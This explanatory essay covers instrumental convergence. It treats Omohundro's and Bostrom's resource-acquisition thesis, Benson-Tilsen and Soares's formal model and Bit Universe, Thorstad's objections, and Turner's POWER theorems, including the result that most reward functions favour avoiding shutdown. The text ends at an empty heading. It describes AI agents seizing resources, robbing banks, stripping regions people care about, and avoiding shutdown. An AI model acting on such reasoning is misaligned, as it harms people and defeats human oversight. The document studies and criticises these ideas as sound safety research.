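# Resource acquisition as an instrumental goal, and measuring optimisation power from given starting resources

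## Goals, resources and optimisation: the basic ideas

Resource acquisition is the standard example of an instrumental goal, which is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Suppose a program's only task is to prove a hard theorem. It finds proofs by searching, and it can search far more in a year on a thousand machines than on one. It therefore has a reason to get more machines if it can, even though nobody gave it any interest in computers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

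The reasoning would hardly change if the agent were trying to design a bridge or cure malaria instead of proving the theorem. The case has interested philosophers and AI researchers because it suggests that one can predict something about a capable agent without knowing its goal. But we can know that an agent will look for more resources and still know little about how much it will end up with. An agent that starts with an old laptop has the same reason to acquire more as one that starts with a data centre, but the two will probably fare very differently. So will two agents with identical laptops, if one is better at turning what it has into more.

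### Agents and their goals

The theorem prover's final goal, which it values for its own sake, is the proof. Getting more machines is an instrumental goal. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by their expected effect on its goals. The word does not imply consciousness or human feeling. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose papers started the modern discussion, used nearly the same concept. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, regardless of whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

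Economists usually make "expected effect" exact by using a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own standard. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose the theorem prover's utility is 1 if it has a proof by the end of the year and 0 if it doesn't. Searching immediately on its single machine would give it a 5 per cent chance of success, while spending the first month obtaining nineteen more machines would give it a 40 per cent chance. The expected utilities are 0.05 and 0.40, so it obtains the machines, even though computers appear nowhere in its utility function. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares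 this to aeroplane passengers, who all have tickets, though it would be silly to conclude that they enjoy buying them.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a group at Utrecht University, objects that a program whose goal exists only inside its search space has no reason to step outside that space for more computers. This seems right for much software. A chess engine that ranks legal moves cannot choose to rent a server, and making it stronger at chess does not add that option. Arbital similarly concedes that a system will not see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more hardware, or unless training has rewarded it for behaviour that happened to bring in more. So the opening example holds for a theorem prover that can act in the world beyond the proof, and that has either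 some picture of its own place in that world or a history of reward for such behaviour.

### What counts as a resource

Economists had to define a resource long before theorem provers existed. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) argued that economics studies choice among ends of differing importance when time and means are limited and have more than one possible use. It has no special concern with material things. His simplest case is a man alone, dividing his day between work and leisure. The man's hours count as means because he has only twenty-four of them and can spend them on either.

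A resource is anything that can serve several goals and that an agent uses up or ties down by using it for one of them. The opportunity cost of using it one way is the best other use the agent could have made of it. If using something has an opportunity cost for an agent, it is a resource for that agent. This depends on the agent's goals, so a resource for one agent may not be a resource for another.

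Computing time can easily be switched between tasks. An hour on a processor can go to the proof search, a weather forecast or improving the search program, but an hour spent on one is not available for the others. Computing also depends on other resources. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) count time, energy, entropy and free energy (energy still available to do work) among the physical requirements of computation, and they note that a trade-off between running time and memory is central to the theory of computational complexity.

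Sunlight that nobody can capture does not count as a resource. The light leaving the solar system carries an enormous amount of energy, but no one has a collector in its path, so no one gives up anything by leaving it alone. A panel there would create a choice, since light that charges a battery cannot also heat a greenhouse. Scarcity alone is not enough either. In Robbins's example, the manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if people could not exchange it or save it for later, they had nothing to decide about it. And where means are ample enough to cover every want, using them for one purpose does not require giving up another.

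Know-how is not a resource by the opportunity-cost test. If the theorem prover discovers a useful lemma, it can apply the lemma in ten searches at once and still have it afterwards. The lemma is more naturally counted as part of the agent's skill, although the machine time used to find it was a resource.

An agent's endowment consists of the resources it holds at the start of the period over which it is judged. The choice of period matters because machines the agent worked to obtain last year are part of this year's endowment.

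### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These are drives to model their own operation, improve themselves, represent their goals as explicit utility functions and behave like rational economic agents. Omohundro also expected them to protect those utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Computation and physical action both need space, time, matter and free energy, he reasoned, and "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

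His favourite illustration is a chess robot that values only winning games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he observes that the robot needs computing power for its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, and he concludes that it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. The argument shows that the robot has a motive to get money, but not that it would choose robbery. To predict a particular method of acquisition, one has to show that it beats the alternatives. Arbital illustrates this with a trip to San Francisco. If you badly want to go, buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home, but it is a poor plan when someone else sells the seat for $400. It is far from obvious that robbery beats the alternatives for a robot in a town with police and an honest market for chess lessons. "Acquire resources somehow" is harder to beat because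 it covers many more plans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states roughly that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

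Bostrom's version differs from Omohundro's in three ways. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though filing one serves most people's purposes. His thesis takes account of an agent's situation as well as its goals, which allows for an agent whose goal would normally favour acquisition but whose circumstances do not. And his formal statement refers to "many intelligent agents", while Omohundro's talk refers to almost every sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom was not entirely consistent about this, since he wrote "almost any intelligent agent" in his lead-in. Both versions claim convergence only for instrumental goals, so a paperclip maker and a diamond maker may both want energy yet share no final goals.

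Arbital offers a rough way to define "a wide range" of goals. It considers every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as a utility function an agent could feasibly pursue, and calls a strategy convergent if it seems that the best available plans for at least 90 per cent of these functions would include it. Nobody has done the count, and the 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but the definition shows that the claim is about most goals and allows exceptions. For example, someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not fell it for timber, even if doing so would serve most other goals.

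Arbital also says that an agent has a use for every unit of energy if, for any plan it might follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. The goal of making paperclips meets this condition. Less obviously, so does the goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, because more energy allows thicker walls around the button and a longer supply of repairs, and each addition slightly raises the probability of success. Later work formalised this kind of reasoning as a theorem in a simple model.

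### Why the value of a resource depends on technology

Bostrom thinks even an agent with no rivals could have reason to keep acquiring resources beyond some comfortable level, such as enough computing power to run its own mind. People accumulate much of their wealth for status, which is worthless to an agent without a society, but such an agent could have other uses for matter and energy. How much these are worth to it depends on what its technology lets it do with them. With mature technology, it could turn almost any matter into computers that let it think faster and for longer, into backups and defences, or into whatever it finally values.

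Technology also changes how hard it is to acquire resources. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An agent able to make one could collect the resources of many star systems with roughly the effort of a single launch, so even a small benefit from each extra system might make this worthwhile. Bostrom also accepts that an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or cannot convert raw matter into anything useful, may do best to leave the material resources it already has as they are.

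Economists reached a similar view from the history of mining. *Resourceship* (Bradley, 2007) recounts the work of Erich Zimmermann, who held that resources "become". Zimmermann wrote in 1933 that before there were people, the Earth had coal beds and oil pools and the sun shone, "but there were no resources". Bradley also quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who considered petroleum a useless black liquid before the age of the automobile. *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth* (Hill, 1990) extended Zimmermann's idea to obstacles, which a new technique can sometimes turn into resources.

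The thesis makes a physical claim that could be false, which is that the same few things (matter, energy, space and computing time) are useful to agents with nearly every goal. This is more than the truism that resources, if defined as things that serve several goals, are useful for many goals. The claim may well be false for an agent with poor technology, since a hunter-gatherer has few uses for a tonne of bauxite. It becomes more plausible as technology improves, because better technology lets an agent turn the same material into more kinds of thing. The argument therefore depends a good deal on Bostrom's remark about technology.

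It also complicates the notion of an endowment. Two agents on the same oilfield have very different prospects if only one has a refinery. The refinery is a resource, so it belongs in the endowment. Knowledge of how to build one could count as either endowment or skill, and an observer who wants to compare the two agents has to decide which before starting.

### Optimisation, and how resources feed back into it

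Informally, to optimise is to steer towards outcomes that would be unlikely by chance. A page of random symbols will be gibberish, and one could fill such pages for the lifetime of the universe without producing an interesting proof. A process that produces valid proofs week after week must be doing something other than drawing symbols at random. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, bases his account of intelligence on this contrast. He considers how rare equally good solutions are among all the possibilities, with random selection as the baseline, and expresses that rarity in bits.

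However, improbable outcomes do not always come from skill. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without foresight, and Yudkowsky does not want it to count as intelligent on the scale of human engineers. He argues that engineers with the same 3.85 billion years, and the same 10^44 or so experiments, would have made far better things than biology has. No one can test this, but the reason for the comparison is sound. Very large resources can make up for very little skill, so we can learn little about an agent from an impressive result until we know what resources it had.

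Resources and skill also build on each other over time. Resources give an agent more options, skill selects among them, and some of the results are further resources. Suppose the theorem prover begins with one machine. It can search all day, or search by day and sell its computing time at night. A skilled agent might work out that three months of night work would pay for a second machine, which would let it take on work too big for one. An unskilled agent might spend the same earnings on lottery tickets. Omohundro notes that speed matters because an agent that acquires a resource sooner can use it for longer. Efficiency matters for much the same reason, since a better search algorithm has to be developed only once and improves every later search.

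Each turn of the loop uses time that could have gone to the theorem, because an hour sold to a customer can't be spent searching for a proof. Expansion is worthwhile only while the extra machines will add more search time before the deadline than it took to get them. After that, the program does better to stop trading and search. An agent that valued machines for their own sake might not stop. Arbital gives this as a reason why a paperclip maximiser would be worse at making paperclips if it also valued resources for their own sake, since it might keep the steel instead of using it.

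## A formal model in which indifferent agents use up resources

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines a small mathematical universe in which one can prove when an agent will take resources from a place it does not care about. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He and Benson-Tilsen credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. The proofs are short, and they expect readers already convinced by Omohundro to find the theorems trivial. But the proofs required them to state their assumptions, so a sceptic can check which ones the conclusion depends on.

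Some sceptics thought that a powerful agent with no interest in people would leave them alone. Frank Tipler, for instance, asserted that resources are too abundant for such an agent to bother with ours. To test this view, the model has to include places to which the agent is indifferent.

### Regions, actions and resources

The universe consists of n separate regions, and time passes in steps. Suppose an agent has a greenhouse that it cares about and a wood next door that it doesn't. At each step, region i is in some state s_i, and the agent chooses an action for every region. A transition function T_i gives the region's next state from its present state and the agent's action there:

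next state of region i = T_i(a, s_i)

Nothing that happens in the wood appears in the greenhouse's function, so smoke cannot drift from one to the other.

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and it cannot give the same item to two regions at once. Allocating an item therefore has an opportunity cost, since a saw in the wood is unavailable in the greenhouse. The agent's actions in a region depend on what it has allocated there, so it cannot fell a tree without a saw. One action, HALT, needs no resources, so the agent always has an available action.

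A second transition function, N_i(R_i, a, s_i), gives the set of resources that come back when the agent allocates the set R_i to region i and takes action a. The pool at the next step contains everything that came back from any region, plus everything the agent held in reserve.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also allow non-physical items, and represent a technology as an item that unlocks certain actions, such as turning ore into steel. This suits machines better than know-how, because an item in the model can be in only one region at a time, so an agent would need ten copies of a lemma to use it in ten regions at once. They represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region useless until it has spent whatever the journey requires.

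Each region has its own utility function, and the agent's total utility is their sum:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

U depends only on the final state. A strategy lists the actions and allocations for every step, and it is feasible if the agent always has the items the strategy requires. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy leads to the highest U. If several tie, the model does not specify which one the agent follows.

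### Free lunches and cheap lunches

An action a in region i is null if every resource it returns was already in the allocated set, that is, if N_i(R_i, a, s_i) ⊆ R_i. Watering the tomatoes is null, even if it helps them grow. A non-null action returns at least one resource that was not in the allocated set.

An action preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it put in, that is, if N_i(R_i, a, s_i) ⊇ R_i. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. Felling trees with a saw that never wears out would be a cheap lunch, because the agent gets back the saw along with the timber. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to start, such as picking up fallen branches by hand.

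Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", because a panel takes energy to make and later returns it. Their formal definition is stricter and requires every single action to return its inputs, so a panel that takes three years to return its energy does not qualify if a step lasts one year. The proofs would probably still hold if the agent had no other use for that energy in the meantime, but as written they cover fewer investments than the example suggests.

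The agent is indifferent to region i if U_i is constant, meaning U_i(s) = U_i(s′) for every pair of states s and s′. The agent in the example is indifferent to the wood if it gives the same score to an ancient forest and a field of stumps.

### The three theorems

The theorems also require the cheap lunch to be compatible with the strategy, meaning that it borrows only items the strategy leaves unused.

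**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in that region. Then there is an optimal strategy that includes a non-null action in region i.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy that brings in nothing new from the wood and adds the cheap lunch to it. The lunch returns whatever it borrows, so at every step the agent's pool is at least as large as under the original strategy, and the agent can carry out the rest of its plan unchanged. The greenhouse ends up in the same state, and the agent is indifferent to any change in the wood. The new strategy therefore scores the same as the old one, so it is also optimal.

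A free lunch borrows no resources, so it is compatible with every strategy. The theorem therefore holds for free lunches whatever the agent values in the other regions.

This result is weak because it concerns only *some* optimal strategy. If the greenhouse is already at its ideal temperature, an agent that gathers firewood and an agent that leaves it on the ground both behave optimally. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to expect an indifferent agent to enter the wood, though it does make it hard to prove that the agent will stay out.

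**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without anything from region i. Suppose a plan b for those regions would achieve more than u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply the extra resources that b needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

The proof uses the agent's indifference to region i, which means that region always contributes the same amount, c, to the score. A strategy that brings in nothing new from region i scores at most u + c. The cheap lunch combined with plan b scores U(b) + c, which is higher, so every optimal strategy brings in something new from region i. In the example, if firewood would make the greenhouse better than the agent could make it otherwise, every optimal plan takes something from the wood. This condition is close to Arbital's condition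 for having a use for more energy.

**Theorem 3** drops the assumption of complete indifference. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst possible states of region i. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

U(b) > u + Δ

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i.

The proof considers the worst case, in which the lunch leaves region i in the state the agent likes least, while a strategy that took nothing would have left it in the state the agent likes most. These states differ in value to the agent by Δ, and the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ, so the agent still does better by taking something. If the finest possible wood is worth 3 units more to the agent than the worst, and firewood would add 5 units to the greenhouse's value, then caring about the wood does not stop the agent from using it.

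If firewood would add only 2 units, Theorem 3 does not apply, but the agent may still take some, because gathering a few branches might subtract far less than 3 units. The inequality is sufficient for exploitation but not necessary.

All three theorems establish only that a non-null action occurs at some point. An agent that picks up one branch and then does nothing more satisfies them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares needed a more specific example to show that an agent would use up all of a region's resources.

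### The Bit Universe

Every region of the Bit Universe contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn up to one bit in each region. Each burned bit yields one unit of energy and permanently becomes an X. The agent can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, at most once per region per step. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the sum, over all regions, of the number of 1s in the region times its weight.

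Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. They show that if the other regions start with at least m bits set to 0, every optimal strategy burns all of h's bits, or all but one. Suppose an optimal strategy left two bits in h unburned. If a 0 remains outside h, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside h, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because h alone has not yielded enough energy to flip them all. It could have burned one of the spare bits in h instead, and used the other to make sure that the bit it saved ended up as a 1. The agent does better in both cases, so the original strategy wasn't optimal.

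A small example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows how caring about h changes this. Region h holds four 1-bits, and another region, g, holds four 0-bits. The agent starts with no energy and values each 1 in g at 1 and each 1 in h at w.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of g's bits to get the energy to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s in g. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to flip all four of g's bits. Burning only one bit in h achieves nothing, because the agent can then spare one more of g's bits but has no energy to flip it. Each pair of bits it burns in h gives it one more 1 in g.

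| Bits burned in h | 1s in g at the end | Total utility | If w = 0.2 | If w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4w | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each pair costs the agent 2w and gains it 1, so burning pays until w reaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the three plans tie.

Theorem 3 gives the same answer. The best result in g is u = 2 without anything from h, and U(b) = 4 with h's energy. Region h can be worth anything from 0 to 4w, so Δ = 4w, and the condition 4 > 2 + 4w holds whenever w is below 0.5. The match is exact because burning h takes it from its best state to its worst.

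If h starts with four 0s instead, the quantities in Theorem 3 are the same, so the theorem still guarantees burning only when w is below 0.5. But the agent in fact burns h whenever w is below 1, even at a weight such as 0.8, which would save h if it started full of 1s. The agent has eight 0s and must burn one bit for every 1 it makes, so it can have at most four 1s. It puts them where they are worth more, which is g when w is below 1.

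Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point with single bits. An agent may burn a 0 in a region it cares about more and spare a 1 in a region it cares about less, because the 0 was worth nothing as it stood. They also claim that "whatever A's values are, it does not leave region h alone", where A is the agent. This is slightly too strong, because with w = 0.8 and four 1s, the agent has no reason to touch h. They prove only that if h has any positive weight, at most one 0 will remain there at the end.

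This is still bad for residents of h who want some of their bits to be 0. If they want their four bits to read 0110, an agent that gives h a high weight will turn them into 1111, and an agent that gives it a low weight will turn them into XXXX. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the human situation is similar, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

Adding a third region to the same universe lets us examine Tipler's point about abundance. In the case where h starts with four 1s, let the new region contain four bits that are worth nothing to the agent. The agent can burn those bits, flip everything in g and leave h alone. If w is zero, burning h is an equally good plan, so Theorem 1 applies but Theorem 2 doesn't. For any w above zero, every optimal strategy leaves h as it is. So abundance elsewhere can protect a region, provided the agent runs out of uses for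 more energy.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that the agent could take Earth's energy as well as the energy elsewhere. They argue that it would leave the Earth alone only if stripping the biosphere took more resources than it yielded. They doubt that anyone can show this, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. This is a good reply if the agent always has a use for more energy, as Arbital's button-presser does, but it is much weaker if the agent can fully achieve its goal with resources from elsewhere.

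### What the proofs assume

The agent in the model knows everything relevant and always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their results may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would find. They still think a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would very probably strip a region of its resources too, if it could work out how. But their model cannot show at what point a limited agent would start doing this.

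An agent in this model already knows its best strategy, so it doesn't need computers to think with. The model therefore doesn't naturally cover the most familiar reason an AI system might have to acquire resources, such as the theorem prover that would acquire more machines because it doesn't yet know the proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version with limited agents might reveal further convergent goals, including computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

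The model contains no chance either. Each transition function gives exactly one next state, so the agent never needs a reserve against bad luck. The agent also has no deadline, which matters because the argument about burning all of h adds steps to the end of a strategy, and those steps might not fit if time were limited.

Another simplification is that the agent stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this unsatisfactory because it makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to study. They could represent death by adding states in which the agent loses every action that has an effect, and computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires certain resources. They call both devices somewhat ad hoc, and say it is not entirely clear how to build a version in which the agent is part of its environment.

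Dividing the world into separate regions makes it possible to define indifference to a place, but it also removes a common reason for leaving a place alone. A farmer who cares nothing for the neighbouring wood may still want it to stand if its bees pollinate his crops. In the model, destroying the wood cannot hurt the crops, except by depriving the agent of resources it could have taken from the wood later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks the division into regions and the rules for allocating resources among them are so specific that they limit how far the theorems can support a claim about a wide range of situations, but he also thinks there is something importantly right about the underlying idea.

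The separation also prevents anyone from fighting back effectively. Suppose the residents of h could respond to the first burned bit by destroying two of the bits in g. The agent could then get only two 1s in g, the same as if it had left h alone, so any positive w would be enough to protect them. The model excludes this response because nothing in h can affect g. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can handle other agents only if the main agent has a general way to predict the results of its actions in each region, whoever lives there. It will then take whatever course yields the most, which may be trade if the residents are strong enough.

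Finally, in the model, anything the agent keeps in reserve is still there at the next step, without decay or any need for storage or guarding. This is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares can treat extra resources as never harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, claim more cautiously that resources *could* acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints.

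The model can more easily account for the resources used in extraction. In the original illustration, suppose the agent has to burn two bits in h to get one usable unit of energy. Burning all four bits then gives it only one additional 1 in g, and the weight that protects h falls from 0.5 to 0.25. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes capable agents as nearly always extracting resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are worth more than what it takes to get them.

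### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes three easily confused claims: that resources and power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them, and that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Someone who wants to show that AI threatens humanity's future needs to show the third. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his own case. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

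The model can represent an agent's scruples only in its utility function, where they increase Δ. A person who refuses to rob the bank has a Δ larger than the value of the money. Theorem 3 covers agents whose Δ is smaller than the gain. Thorstad finds their behaviour unsurprising, remarking that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning.

He adds that nearly everyone moves resources from one place to another, often rightly. The worrying claim would be that a superintelligent agent is likely to meet a trade-off that it judges worth making and that is large enough to disempower humanity. The theorems do not establish this, and could not, since an agent that picks up a single branch satisfies them. In the Bit Universe, the agent does strip a region almost completely, but only because the model's designers gave it many uses for the energy and a very easy way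 to get it.

Thorstad also asks why region h should have a low weight. The weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could make h's weight large. The agent would then move resources *into* h. He is right, but a large weight helps the residents only if the agent values the right thing about their region. If they want 0110 and the agent values 1s, a larger weight makes matters worse. Thorstad answers that the theorems do nothing to show that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to model, or that the machine's preferences would be independent of ours. He is right that these are extra premises. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they are true, which cannot be settled by a theorem about regions.

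Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), calls one form of the problem "catastrophic underweighting", where an agent gives much less weight than it should to some kinds of human disempowerment. He doubts that advanced systems would make such a crude mistake, partly because language models already show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible reasons. However, an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it were pursuing a goal and could take that option.

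Thorstad raises a related objection, which he calls the wise fool problem. The agent is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet its preferences are as simple as a count of 1s. If its preferences were more sophisticated, he argues, it could resist bad trade-offs in any of the ways that moral philosophers have proposed. Bostrom's defenders would reply with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that cleverness in choosing means does not bring good ends with it. Tarsney explains that this thesis plays a separate part in the argument for catastrophic risk. If the thesis is true, a wise fool is possible, but we would still need a reason to expect anyone to build it.

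Several of Thorstad's proposed remedies look less effective in the model. He suggests bounding the agent's utility function, but the model has only finitely many states, so every utility function is already bounded. A bound would help only if it were tight enough to make the agent's gain elsewhere smaller than its loss in h. He also suggests making the agent averse to risk, but this changes nothing because the model's universe is deterministic.

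Another of his suggestions works better. The agent would multiply each act's utility by its estimate of the probability that people would judge the act not to be morally catastrophic. In the illustration with w = 0, burning h is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 2. If that probability is 1 for leaving h alone, the agent will leave it alone whenever the probability for burning it is below one half. This agent no longer maximises a sum of regional utilities, so the theorems do not apply to it. Its safety would depend on how good its estimates are.

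The model also scores only the final state, not how an agent gets what it uses, so buying firewood and stealing it score the same if they leave the greenhouse and the wood in the same condition. Thorstad objects that such an agent is amoral, in that it does not respond to the reasons why some trade-offs are wrong. Making the agent care more about the wood could partly answer him. But a person who refuses to steal even when stealing would lead to a better outcome is not maximising any utility function over final states, and the three theorems do not cover such an agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for this when they name two ways to avoid the dangerous behaviour. Designers could choose a utility function that gives the agent the right incentives in regions where people live, or they could avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function at all.

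## From resources to options: how general the result is

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote the rules for resources into their model by hand, so their conclusion might not hold under different rules. Later theorists left resources out and asked what an agent can bring about from its present position. In this literature, an agent's power is the range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, that it can bring about. Money widens that range for the theorem prover, as would a password or an extra year before the deadline. Power in this sense need not involve ruling over anyone, and even a hermit has more of it when his larder is full.

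### POWER as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a number called POWER. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning (training by reward). A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, and each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a policy picks an action for every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from state s onwards under the best policy.

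V* measures how well the agent can do at one goal. To measure how well it can do at goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

They subtract R(s) because the agent doesn't control the state it starts in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A robot in a corridor can either press its off switch, which turns it off for good, or walk to the door of a workshop, where it must choose one of two benches and stay there. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the robot's POWER is 1/2 once it is off. It collects R(off) at every step, so V* is R(off)/(1 − γ), which the formula reduces to R(off), and the average of R(off) is 1/2. At the workshop door, the robot can pick the bench with the higher reward, and the larger of two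 such random numbers averages 2/3. Its POWER is higher at the door because it can end up in two places instead of one. With n benches, the average is n/(n + 1), so the second bench adds 1/6 and the hundredth adds about 1/10,000.

### Why most reward functions favour the workshop

These figures depend on how likely we think each reward function is. Someone who was sure that the robot's only reward came from being off would give the off state the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most reward functions" in a way that did not depend on such beliefs, by shuffling rewards between states.

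The three numbers in any reward function, say 3 for off, 1 for bench A and 0 for bench B, can be assigned in six different orders. Off gets the highest number in two of them, and one of the benches gets it in the other four. A patient robot, which cares only about where it ends up, does best to enter the workshop in those four cases.

In the general argument, we swap the rewards of off and bench A. If off was strictly best before the swap, bench A is strictly best after it. Every reward function that favours the switch therefore has a partner that favours the workshop, and no two of them share a partner. So for any three numbers, the orders that favour the switch cannot outnumber those that favour the workshop.

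The swap works because the workshop contains a relabelled copy of what the switch offers. The result can hold at every discount rate when one action's possible futures contain an exact copy of another's, including the timing, but few environments are so regular. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For these agents, the only things that matter are the states, or cycles of states, they could end up in.

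This version implies that most reward functions make it better for the agent to avoid shutdown, because an off state it can never leave is only one of the many places where it could end up. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

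"Most" here means at least half of the orders, counting each order equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some orders may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems are about options, and they only conjecture, by extrapolation, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

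### Why an agent may pass up the more powerful position

An agent does not always head for the state with the most POWER, as Turner warns in a blog post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and leaves college open afterwards. Trade school has more POWER, because all three careers are still available from there. With random rewards like the robot's, POWER is 3/4 for trade school and 2/3 for college. But a student whose best career requires college has no reason to go to trade school first. If each career is equally likely to be the best, two students in three go straight to college. Turner and colleagues include a small decision process with the same figures in their paper.

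The same thing could happen if trade school offered a large grant instead of a third career. The example shows that no theorem can let us predict an agent's destination just from knowing which state has the most resources. We also need to know where the agent starts and how far out of its way the resources are. POWER is an average, across goals, of how well the agent could do, whereas the prediction depends on how many goals favour each route.

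POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery just because you are free to pick the winning ticket. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows.

Their example has five possible end states, and an agent can reach two of these, the hidden ones, only by choosing the right action from an astronomical number. With uniformly random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. These agents are in the same position in the same environment and differ only in skill. Skill can also change which branch gives an agent more power. One branch leads to two easy end states, and the other leads to one easy and two hidden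 ones. The fully informed agent has more power on the second branch, while an ordinary agent has more on the first.

Turner later became much more critical of this work. In a note added in 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorems, he still considers the narrow technical claims correct but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because he thinks it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) explains that reward changes the network during training but does not ensure that the trained system will go on to maximise reward in new circumstances.

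Turner and Tadepalli replace the requirement of optimal behaviour with a requirement that the agent's decision-making be retargetable, which means roughly that changing some parameter, such as the goal it receives, can redirect its choices to different outcomes. If Pac-Man reaches one outcome by going left and several by going right, and we can retarget the player to any of them, then more parameter settings will make it go right than left. This extends the argument to imperfect agents, but the argument still counts parameter settings, which designers do not choose at random.

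### Random agents and three grades of convergence

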